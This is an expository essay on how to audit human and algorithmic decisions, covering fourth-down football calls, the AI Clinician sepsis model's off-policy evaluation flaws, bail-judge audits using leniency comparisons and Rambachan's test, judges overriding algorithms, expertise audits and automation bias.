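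In 2006 the economist David Romer compared these options by expected points and found that coaches kicked too often. But the choice with the most expected points isn't always the one most likely to win the game. Suppose a team is four points behind with seconds left. A field goal is almost certain to succeed and is worth about 3 points, while a touchdown attempt that works one time in five is worth about 1.4. The kick has more expected points, but the team would still lose by a point. Romer avoided most of this problem by studying the first quarter, when points are a fair substitute for winning. Later analysts used the probability of winning and reached the same conclusion. That objective also makes attitude to risk irrelevant, since the only results that matter are winning and losing. A coach may still be thinking of his job, if owners forgive a cautious defeat more readily than a failed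 gamble. That would explain his choice, but a team that wants to win need not accept it as a justification.

The remaining difficulty is estimating the probabilities. In *Analytics, have some humility*, the statisticians Ryan Brill, Ronald Yurko and Abraham Wyner use data on 229,635 first-down plays from only 4,101 games with a winner. Every play in a game shares the same result, so the data contain much less information than the same number of independent plays would. They resampled the games to create 101 alternative datasets, fitted a full decision model to each, and counted how many of the models agreed on the best call.

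In one of their examples, a 2023 game, the Patriots trailed the Colts by four points, needed three yards for a first down and were 17 yards from the end zone. A public model by the analyst Ben Baldwin strongly favoured going for it, estimating that this would raise the probability of winning by 3.6 percentage points. The statisticians' model put the gain at 1.1 points, with a 90% interval from −4 to 5, and only 56% of the resampled models favoured going for it, so an auditor could not fairly fault a coach for either choice.

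Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, they were confident of the best call in 48%, where at least 83% of the resampled models gave the same answer. They classed the call as uncertain in 27%, where fewer than 67% of the models did. They argue that analysts should judge coaches only on the clearer calls. On those calls, coaches made the right choice 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% of the time when they should have gone for it. So Romer's conclusion still holds, although a critic who faults a coach for a particular kick will often lack the evidence.

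Even these figures overstate what the data can show, because resampling does not reveal errors in the model itself. The public data, for example, round the distance to whole yards and omit the play the coach had in mind. The Philadelphia Eagles have a pushing play for very short distances that succeeds far more often than the league average, so the right call for them may be wrong for another team.

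### How the AI Clinician chose a dose

Sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by infection, is a harder test. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they do not know the best balance between the two. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to find it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the sequence of actions with the greatest long-term reward.

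They took the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital and divided each into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to sort patients at each step into 750 groups, which served as the states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor made 25 possible actions. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned a reward of 100, and one who died earned −100. The researchers then counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each dose, leaving out moves that they saw fewer than five times. The value of giving dose *a* in state *s* is

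Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every state *s′* the patient might be in four hours later. P is the probability of reaching *s′*, R is the reward for reaching it, and V is the value of continuing with the best doses from then on. The discount factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The "optimal" dose in a state is the one with the highest Q.

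This definition involved several disputed choices. The reward treats survival with severe brain damage as equal to full recovery. It is also based on long-term survival rather than short-term targets such as blood pressure. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) defends that choice by citing evidence that better short-term readings can go with worse survival. Any audit based on the system has a different problem, because the records list laboratory results at the time of sampling, so the AI Clinician sometimes had results that the doctors were still waiting for. An auditor who compared a doctor's dose with the system's could fault the doctor for ignoring a result she had not seen.

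The team tested the system on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. The estimated value was 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave, and it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with their 17%. Patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations had the lowest mortality.

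The estimate of 84.5 should have raised suspicion. If survival is worth 100 and death −100, an average of 84.5 means that at most about 8% of patients die, and discounting lowers that limit further. Of the patients in these units, 16.4% died in hospital. The estimate therefore implied that better doses of two familiar treatments would prevent at least half of all deaths.

### Valuing treatment that nobody followed

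No patient in the records had a doctor who was following the AI Clinician, so the team had to use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would have done from records made under another. Their method, importance sampling, gives most weight to the patients who happened to receive what the new policy recommends. A patient's weight is

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new policy and the doctors would give the dose she received at each step. The symbol ∏ means that the method multiplies these ratios together. Suppose doctors give the recommended dose half the time. A patient who received it at all three steps of a short stay counts as 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patients, standing in for the seven others whose treatment departed from the recommendations. Anyone who received a different dose even once counts as zero. The value of the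 new policy is the weighted average of the outcomes.

With 13 steps, only one patient in 8,192 would have treatment that matched the policy's advice at every step. The AI Clinician's team reduced this problem by assuming that their policy followed its own advice 99% of the time and picked another dose otherwise. Patients whose treatment differed from the advice then received a small weight instead of none.

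In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed how badly this can go wrong with a similar model and the same Boston database. Several of them had also helped create the AI Clinician. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had any weight in the estimate, and those patients stayed for 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. By one standard estimator, the best policy was never to give fluids or vasopressors. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy throughout were those whose doctors had seen no need for either, and most of them were less ill to begin with.

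Gottesman and colleagues also undermined the finding that patients do best when their doses match the recommendations. They found the same pattern for a policy of random doses and for a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are small, so distance from the recommendation largely reflects how ill the patient was. The recommendations also depended on how patients were clustered into states. With 100 states instead of 750, restarting the clustering from a different random point left only 26% of the recommendations unchanged.

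Searching for the best dose makes such errors worse because it tends to select doses that look good by luck. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a similar criticism from 2019, that common treatments for the sickest patients have reliably poor results, while rare ones have noisy estimates, some of them very high. If 40% of patients in some state die whatever the dose, a dose that doctors tried five times still has a 1 in 13 chance of showing no deaths. With 25 doses in each of 750 states, the search will find many doses that look good by chance.

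Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019 because a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the clinicians in most runs. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the zero-drug estimate is meaningless because it draws only on the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy did not share this flaw, since it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They had also restricted it to treatments that doctors use fairly often, and in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose. This reply answers the charge that the system had just learned to withhold treatment, but it does not show that the estimate of 84.5 was sound, because a method that keeps a small and unusual group of patients can give misleading estimates for any policy. The team agreed that off-policy evaluation was very difficult and said the system was nowhere near ready for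 use with patients.

### Sepsis research in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have been narrower. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied only when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, using records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to Lesnick's summary for JournalFeed, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin under the model, compared with the 31% who did, and treatment that matched the model was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital.

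This result is still an association. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, explains the study using the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to account for a result. An odds ratio of 0.81 for a common outcome gives an E-value of 1.46. A factor missing from the records could explain the whole result if it made both agreement with the model and survival about one and a half times as likely, which is not much in intensive care. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, argues that reinforcement learning is better than an ordinary observational study at telling causes from associations because it can combine inputs that change over time. Reinforcement learning still cannot adjust for factors missing from the records, however. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents the benefit as established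 in its headline, but quotes a specialist, Natalie Achamallah, who says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines how far patient records can be used to compare treatment policies in ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulation built from the Boston data. Only about one in eight of its combinations of state and dose occurs often enough in the records to estimate what happens next, so the rest depend on assumptions. If rare doses are assumed to work like the average of the common ones, a policy of random doses achieves 78% survival, the same as the doctors. If rare doses are assumed to kill, survival is 1% with random doses and 42% with the doctors' choices.

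Alif and colleagues therefore give each policy a range, and call one policy better than another only if its entire range is above the other's. Among comparisons that involve rare doses, only 6.6% pass without further assumptions, and they could not show that any policy they examined was better than either the doctors or random doses. If one assumes that rare doses have no hidden benefit, 46.3% pass, but that assumption cannot be confirmed from the records.

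The four-hour steps are another source of false optimism. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examines insulin dosing, where a nurse may see a high glucose reading and raise the dose within minutes. When both events fall into one time step, the reading often looks like a result of the dose. In a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients, every model trained on four-hour steps did worse than the treatment it had learned from. Retrospective evaluation of models trained on such steps predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved. A sepsis model might do better or worse, but many use the same four-hour steps.

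Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind from 2016 to 2026. Only three tested their models prospectively on people, and 45 relied entirely on past records. Veeva's trial listing *AI Clinician XP2* describes a study with 64 participants in which senior intensive care doctors evaluate the AI Clinician as it runs in real time. The study can show whether doctors find the advice sensible, but it is far too small to detect a difference in deaths.

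Newer systems have the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies language models to the task but still estimates the value of their advice from past records. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that off-policy value estimates cannot fairly compare policies trained on different rewards, so even a perfect estimator would not settle which outcomes should count most. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes a more modest test, which changes a simulated patient's condition and checks whether the advice changes as treatment guidelines say it should. This test can expose dangerous advice, but it does not establish the best dose. For now, an auditor could use these models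 to pick out unusual doses for review, but not to conclude that a doctor gave the wrong dose.

### People short of time

Some researchers think that the classical standard is wrong even when the numbers are available. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people have too little time, information and mental capacity to find the best action, so they "satisfice", or take the first one that is good enough. In the 1980s Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. A commander would recognise the kind of fire, think of a suitable action, imagine carrying it out, and go ahead unless he foresaw a problem. Klein's work helped found the field of naturalistic decision making, which studies how experts decide in real conditions. On this view, an auditor would be wrong to fault a commander for not weighing alternatives, because the building would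 have burned down while he did so.

Defenders of expected utility reply that it ranks actions without prescribing how people should think. It can explain why a quick rule is better. A full assessment of the infection patient, like a slow test, is not worth doing if the delay would do more harm than the better choice would prevent, so treating at once can have the highest expected utility. A clinician can't work this out at the bedside, because she would have to do the assessment to learn whether it was worth doing. But a hospital can compare rules of thumb across thousands of past patients and teach her the best one. The auditor then asks whether she followed a good rule or had a reason to depart from it.

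Satisficing also requires numbers, because someone has to choose the limit for what counts as "good enough". If expected harm must be below 2.5 units, treatment passes and waiting fails. If the limit is 3.5, both pass.

Time pressure doesn't explain the pattern on fourth down either. Hurried coaches might make scattered mistakes, but on the clear calls they were wrong 51% of the time when they should have gone for it and only 9% of the time when they should have kicked. They could also reduce the time pressure by bringing a chart prepared during the week.

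The critics have a stronger case when no one can list the possible outcomes, as in a fire unlike any on record. Expected utility cannot be calculated then, and an auditor can only check simpler requirements, such as whether the commander kept an escape route open. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who began with opposite views of expert judgment, agreed in 2009 that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had the chance to learn it. Fire commanders often meet both conditions, but doctors treating sepsis may not, because outcomes come late and depend on much besides the dose.

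### Choices that change what a person values

All these standards take the person's values as given, but some choices change them. Suppose a patient must decide whether to have a leg amputated or risk a spreading infection. She counts losing the leg as 30 units of harm before the decision, but might count it as 10 after two years without it, as people often adapt to disability better than they expect. The verdict of an audit could depend on which figure the auditor uses. The experience may have changed what she cares about, so the later figure is not simply a correction of the earlier one.

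Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws on the work of three philosophers. Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for big decisions that transform a person, are hard to undo and leave her aware of the life she did not choose. L. A. Paul argues that a person cannot fully judge some experiences in advance, because she does not know what they will be like and they may change her preferences. Agnes Callard describes how people can work towards a value they do not yet fully understand, as someone might take up music hoping to come to love it.

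Ji worries that a forecast makes such a choice look like an ordinary gamble. A system may correctly estimate a student's chance of a job in computing, but not what she will come to want from her work, and AI is changing those jobs while she trains for them. Ji does not measure how often people are misled in this way, but the point about prediction does not depend on such measurements. Even with a better estimate of what will happen, the student would still have to decide whether to judge it by her present values or her later ones.

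Forecasts can still help. The patient could hear how earlier patients, including those who never adapted, felt before losing a leg and two years afterwards. An auditor can check whether anyone told her this, whether she had time to think, and whether the surgeon considered a treatment that would have kept both options open. If her earlier and later values support different choices, the auditor has no neutral measure for judging either choice a mistake.

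## Finding human errors in past records

A surgeon may see only a few patients who must choose between losing a leg and risking their lives, but a bail judge decides thousands of similar cases. With so many records, auditors can find mistakes they couldn't see in any single file. For example, a judge might regularly release defendants who are likely to miss their court dates while jailing others who would have turned up.

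### What the records leave out

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. The decision should depend mainly on the risk that the defendant, if released, would fail to appear in court or commit a crime. An auditor checking these decisions would want to know how every defendant would behave if released, but the records contain this only for the defendants whom judges released. Researchers call this gap selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

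Judges know things that are not in the records, so an auditor can be wrong to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and criminal history. Suppose 100 defendants match on all three. A judge releases 80, of whom 8 miss court, and jails 20. The auditor would estimate that only 2 of those 20 would have missed court, and conclude that there was little point in jailing them. But if the judge jailed them because they had talked about leaving the state, the true number might be 15.

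Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, argue that almost every dataset has this flaw and that datasets usually also fail to capture all the decision-maker's goals. Collecting more cases of the same kind does not help. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how fair and accurate an algorithm trained on such records could be. If judges acted on unrecorded information, the data may narrow the answer only to a range. To get a single figure, the researcher has to make the same two assumptions as the airline pricing study: that the records leave out nothing important and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

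Some mistakes can be detected without data on outcomes. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after an unexpected loss by a state university's football team. Nothing the judges privately knew about the defendants could justify the difference. But the finding doesn't show whether the judges were too harsh after losses or too lenient the rest of the time.

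### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Judges differ widely in how many defendants they release. In New York City, the release rate of the most lenient fifth of judges was nearly 25 percentage points higher than that of the least lenient fifth, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan. If cases are assigned to judges at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' records then show what many of the people jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

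Suppose the auditor looks at a group of defendants with low forecast risk, and counts what happens to every 100 of them:

| | Released | Released and missed court | Jailed | Jailed, but would have missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 95 | 8 | 5 | 0 to 5 |
| A strict judge | 70 | 5 | 30 | 3 to 8 |

The lenient judges' results show that between 8 and 13 of every 100 such defendants would miss court if all of them went free. Five of the strict judge's defendants missed court, so 3 to 8 of the 30 she jailed, or between 10% and 27%, would have missed it if released. The auditor can work this out without knowing what she saw in the courtroom.

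Lenient judges' records can also help test an algorithm. The algorithm ranks the people a lenient judge released by risk and "jails" the riskiest until its release rate matches a strict judge's. The auditor knows how they all behaved because the lenient judge released them. If a smaller share of the remaining defendants missed court than of those the strict judge released, the algorithm appears to have made better choices. But some of the credit may belong to the lenient judge, who had already jailed the defendants who worried her most.

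A third method estimates how all defendants would behave if released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so that hardly any outcomes are missing. If no such judge exists, they extend the trend from the actual judges. For example, if misconduct among released defendants is 12% for judges who release 70% of defendants, 14% for those who release 80% and 16% for those who release 90%, a straight line gives 18% for a judge who releases everyone.

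All these methods require that cases be assigned to judges at random. In New York this seems to hold among judges who work in the same courtroom and shift. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) checked this in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* by testing whether defendants' characteristics were related to the leniency of their judges. The methods also require that judges affect the outcome only by releasing or jailing the defendant. If lenient judges more often order treatment for addiction, the treatment may make their defendants more likely to appear in court, and the auditor will underestimate the risk of the people whom strict judges jailed.

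The method also requires some very lenient judges. If even the most lenient release only 75 of every 100 defendants, the outcomes of the other 25 are unknown and the range becomes too wide to be much use, so the auditor has to rely on the trend line. But the method does not require judges to agree about who is risky. A lenient judge may jail some people whom a strict judge would release.

### Bail in New York

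In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City. They trained an algorithm on data from released defendants and simulated what would happen if its ranking decided who went to jail. Crime could fall by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or the share in jail could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. These gains are estimates, because the researchers had to fill in outcomes for jailed defendants whom the algorithm would have released, using the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released.

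A judge may do worse than an algorithm at preventing missed court dates because she also has other goals, such as preventing violence, sparing a defendant who would lose his job, or avoiding blame for a release that goes wrong. An auditor whose standard omits a goal she is entitled to pursue will count some of her good decisions as mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such goals and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. So neither concern about violence nor concern about racial inequality explains why the judges did worse.

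Auditors cannot use past records to account for goals that the data don't capture, such as keeping a parent with her children. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that judges should make more individual decisions when algorithms lack highly relevant information, including morally relevant information. An auditor who lacks the same information cannot tell whether judges made those decisions well.

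The algorithm's ranking may also be unfair. Arnold and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York data without using defendants' race as an input. It recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations. An auditor who used such a ranking as the standard could mark a judge down for treating the two groups more equally. But the judges' decisions were not a neutral standard either. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite an estimate that discrimination caused about two-thirds of the gap between Black and white defendants' release rates.

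### Testing for heart attacks

An untested patient's later records may still show what a doctor missed, unlike those of a jailed defendant. In 2022 the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer published a study of how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. The tests are expensive and carry some risk, but a missed blockage in a coronary artery can kill. The researchers trained a model to predict test results from the information available when the doctor decided.

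The records included results for the patients doctors had tested. Many of these patients had a low forecast risk, and their tests rarely found anything that led to useful treatment, which was evidence of over-testing. Untested patients had no results, so the researchers looked at what happened to them in the weeks after they went home. Many with a high forecast risk had heart attacks or other serious heart problems, or died, which suggested that doctors were also testing too few high-risk patients.

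The doctors might have had good reasons not to test those patients, who could have been too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore excluded patients whose age or other illnesses made the benefit of testing doubtful. They also compared emergency shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer, much like the comparison between strict and lenient judges. Patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts that tested more were less likely to die, while low-risk patients did no better. This is hard to explain if doctors knew which high-risk patients could safely go without a test.

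A doctor who is paid for each test might test too many people, and one who wants to save money might test too few, but neither motive easily explains doing both. Mullainathan and Obermeyer concluded that doctors were misjudging the risk. The doctors seemed to use too simple a picture of it and to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Later illness is an imperfect substitute for a test result, since patients can die for other reasons, but the comparison of shifts makes it less likely that such deaths explain the whole pattern.

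### A test that leaves the judge's preferences open

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges' decisions and compared them with one algorithm. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, argues that this comparison can reveal judges' mistakes only if strong assumptions hold. All the judges would have to weigh jail against missed court dates in the same way, for every kind of defendant, and their private information could not differ from judge to judge. He developed a test for individual judges that drops these assumptions.

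The strict judge described earlier jailed 30 of every 100 low-risk defendants, and at most 27% of those 30 would have missed court. She might also release some high-risk defendants, 40% of whom miss court. If she estimates risk accurately, she must then be willing to release some defendants whose risk is at least 40% and jail some whose risk is 27% or less. No single risk threshold allows both, whatever value she puts on freedom and whatever she learned in the courtroom. In that case, she could have had fewer people in jail and fewer missed court dates by jailing more high-risk defendants and fewer low-risk ones.

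Rambachan divides a defendant's recorded characteristics into *x*₀, which may change how the judge weighs the harms, and *x*₁, which may change only her estimate of the risk. For a judge who decides whom to release based on accurate estimates, every value of *x*₀ must satisfy

max μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ min μ̄₀(x₀, x₁)

Here μ₁ is the share of released defendants who miss court, and μ̄₀ is the highest possible share of jailed defendants who would have missed court if released, which comes from the comparison with lenient judges. The maximum and minimum are over all values of *x*₁. In the example, the left side is at least 40% and the right side at most 27%, so the judge fails the test.

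The test can identify mistakes only if it limits both how much the judge's threshold can vary across kinds of defendant and how risky the jailed defendants could have been. Without the first limit, an auditor could explain any decision as a special preference, and without the second, an auditor could suppose that the judge had foreseen exactly who would abscond.

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases from 2008 to 2013, who had decided 243,118 cases in total. At least 20% of the judges failed. The conclusion held when the researchers let judges' thresholds vary with defendants' race, with race and age, or with race and whether the charge was a felony. The true proportion of judges who make mistakes could be higher, since a judge can pass the test and still make them. But these 25 judges are not a random sample of the city's judges, and New York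 changed its bail law in 2019.

The judges who failed treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. This would fit with judges paying attention to only a few facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* describes a 2001 study in which simple decision trees that used a few facts accurately reproduced British bail decisions. But relying on few facts isn't necessarily a mistake. The same paper reports that military officers who learned simple rules decided as accurately as those who learned more complex methods.

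A judge could also fail Rambachan's test because her preferences depend on something the records omit. Suppose she releases single parents who have no one else to look after their children, because jailing them would do more harm than jailing other defendants. These parents may also miss more court dates when childcare falls through. If the records omit family circumstances, her decisions will look like forecasting errors. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore describe a failure as evidence against the joint claim that the judge estimates risk accurately and that her preferences depend only on the listed characteristics.

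An algorithm should not necessarily replace a judge who makes mistakes. Rambachan simulated replacing such judges partly and fully, and measured social welfare as a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases with the highest and lowest forecast risk, where the mistakes were, did at least as well as the judges and improved worst-case welfare by up to 20%. Letting it decide every case reduced worst-case welfare by up to 25% under some weights, perhaps because the judges knew something useful about the cases in the middle of the range.

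### When judges override an algorithm

Many American courts now give judges an algorithm's risk score and recommendation. A judge who overrides the recommendation may be using something learned in the courtroom or making a mistake. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured which happened more often in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had used such a system for years.

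Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge who differs from the algorithm only in wanting to release more people should have the same misconduct rate. The rates differ only if she ranks defendants' risks differently. Suppose both would release 80 of 100 defendants, but she jails 10 people whom the algorithm would release and releases 10 whom it would jail. If 4 of the 10 she released commit misconduct, and 2 of the 10 she jailed would have done so if released, her choices have added 2 cases of misconduct. No one observes what the jailed defendants would have done, so the researchers estimated such numbers by extending the trend in misconduct across strict and lenient judges at each level of risk.

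On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have achieved a lower misconduct rate by making their overrides at random.

Omitted goals are less of a problem here than in many settings, because the law in that city let judges consider only information relevant to the risk of misconduct. Judges may have had other aims anyway, but the results were similar when the researchers changed the definition of misconduct or looked separately at groups of defendants. In a 2022 version of the paper, Angelova and colleagues also found that the overrides of the judges who did worse widened the gap between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so these judges do not appear to have been giving up accuracy for racial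 fairness. The better judges' overrides generally narrowed that gap.

The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but they were no more experienced than the others. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed this imitation of them, so they probably benefited from unrecorded information. The other judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests that their use of unrecorded information mostly added noise.

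Some of that noise had identifiable causes. After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became more likely to jail unrelated low-risk defendants. They also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as far more important in setting bail than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, addiction and whether a defendant could afford to pay.

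The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of setting bail. If treatment prevents misconduct, some of their apparent skill at forecasting could be skill at choosing release conditions. That would still be a reason to let these judges override the algorithm, but it would change what other judges should learn from them.

### Whether experts know something the model does not

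An expert who forecasts worse than a model may still know something that would improve the model. Rohan Alur and colleagues devised a test for such knowledge in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). The test does not require cases to be randomly assigned to experts.

The auditor starts by pairing patients whose recorded data are identical or nearly so, then randomly swaps the doctor's forecasts within each pair. If the doctor knows nothing relevant beyond the record, the swapped forecasts should fit the outcomes about as well as the originals. Suppose that in each of 20 pairs, exactly one patient turned out to need hospital care and the doctor admitted exactly one. If she admitted the right patient in 16 pairs, random swaps would do at least as well only about 6 times in 1,000. The auditor can conclude that she probably used information that was not in the data, but cannot tell what it was.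 If the patients in a pair are not quite alike, the difference between them could also explain the result.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The doctors' decisions contained information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score could be the better guide overall. This is a reason to combine the two. But an auditor cannot apply the test directly to bail, because the test requires an outcome for both members of each pair.

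Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that audits of this kind measure the wrong thing, because an expert's extra knowledge helps only if it changes what someone does. For example, the clinician should treat the patient with a 10% risk of infection, since that is above the 6.7% threshold for treatment. Suppose examining such patients lets her divide them into equal groups with risks of 7% and 13%. Her forecasts are now better, but she should still treat both groups, so the examination has not helped anyone. If it instead divides them into equal groups with risks of 4% and 16%, she should wait with the first group, which reduces their expected harm from 2 units to 1.2. Averaged over both groups, the examination then reduces expected harm by 0.4 units per patient.

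Shah and colleagues use the term "boundary regret" for the harm from sticking with the model's action after the expert has spoken. They prove that average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the expert, which depends on the harms as well as on what the expert knows. If treatment caused 1 unit of harm instead of 2, the threshold would be 3.3%, and even the examination that separates 4% from 16% would have no value.

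They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with five radiologists and five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. Within each pair, they checked whether the reader's opinion helped the decision most on the same X-rays where it most improved the model's forecast. When missed disease and false alarms counted as equally bad, the two were positively correlated in all 25 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.48. When missing a disease counted as five times as bad as a false alarm, the correlation was about zero. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad, only 7 of the 25 pairs had any cases in which the reader's opinion would have changed the action. Even among the tenth of cases in which reader and model disagreed most, 97% had no estimated boundary regret.

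The researchers had no independent record of who was ill and used the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth, so the exact figures may not apply to patients' outcomes, but the logical point still holds. It also conflicts less with the earlier work than the paper's title suggests, because *Auditing for Human Expertise* presents its test only as a check on a necessary condition for people and algorithms to do better together. A hospital can use the swap test to see whether clinicians know something extra, and boundary regret to help choose which cases to send them.

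### What records can show about one decision

If the assumptions hold, an audit of a large group of decisions can establish that a judge made systematic mistakes and show roughly where. Rambachan also shows how to calculate bounds on the share of her decisions that were mistaken and on the harm they caused. Such findings are good reason to change the judge's training or give her a better forecast. The audit doesn't identify which defendants she should have released, because any defendant may have said something alarming that no one wrote down.

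Evidence about judges in general is even less useful for judging a particular override. The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm does not mean that 90% of their overrides were wrong. In the example with 10 people jailed and 10 released, the judge added 2 cases of misconduct overall, but 6 of the 10 she released stayed out of trouble. Some of those 6 releases may have been excellent decisions and others lucky, but the totals cannot show which were which.

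An auditor also needs many cases to assess one judge reliably. If the usual misconduct rate is about 16%, the rate among 200 released defendants will typically vary by 2.6 percentage points through chance alone, which is more than the average effect Angelova and colleagues found. Among 5,000 defendants, this variation falls to about half a point. If a hospital ranked its doctors on a few dozen overrides each, the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

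Better notes would help auditors use evidence from many cases to judge a single decision. If judges recorded their reason for each override when they made it, an auditor could check whether defendants released because of a new job, for example, had appeared in court more often than the algorithm forecast. If they had, over several hundred cases, a judge who gave the same reason for her next override would have good evidence for that decision, even if the defendant then failed to appear.

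## What it takes for the person to keep the decision

A judge's recorded reason for an override is informative only if she could also have followed the algorithm. A file with no overrides may mean that she agreed every time or that she never had a chance to disagree. To tell these apart, an auditor has to know whether she had agency, meaning that she could make the decision for her own reasons. Agency requires authority to override the system, enough information and skill to judge its advice, and a practical chance to use both, which depends on time, workload and whether dissent is penalized.

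### Checking the conditions

A clinician can lack any one of these even though her name is on the order. Suppose her hospital's software recommends treatment and accepts "wait" only with a consultant's approval, and no consultant is on duty at night. She signs for the drug, but she has no authority to choose "wait". An inspector could discover this by logging in at 3 a.m. and trying to select it.

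In another hospital, she may override freely, but the screen shows "treat" without the 10% risk or the harms behind it. She can't tell whether the system has already allowed for something she noticed at the bedside. Asking her whether she understands the advice is a poor check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which fluent AI assistance gave people a strong sense that they understood, but they learned the least. A better check would be to put some wrong recommendations into practice cases and count how many she catches.

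To keep the decision, a person needs enough time to consider each case. Meyer (2024) points out in *Doing AI* that an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a person needs several minutes to consider one carefully. A loan officer who has to approve or reject 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she spent five minutes on each, she could handle only 96. She will therefore approve most of them with little or no reading, even if her job description gives her discretion.

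A penalty for dissent is harder to see because nobody needs to write it down. If a hospital investigates bad outcomes only when the clinician overrode the system, following the advice is always safer for her, even when she is fairly sure it is wrong.

### Automation bias

People who meet all these conditions may still defer to a machine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

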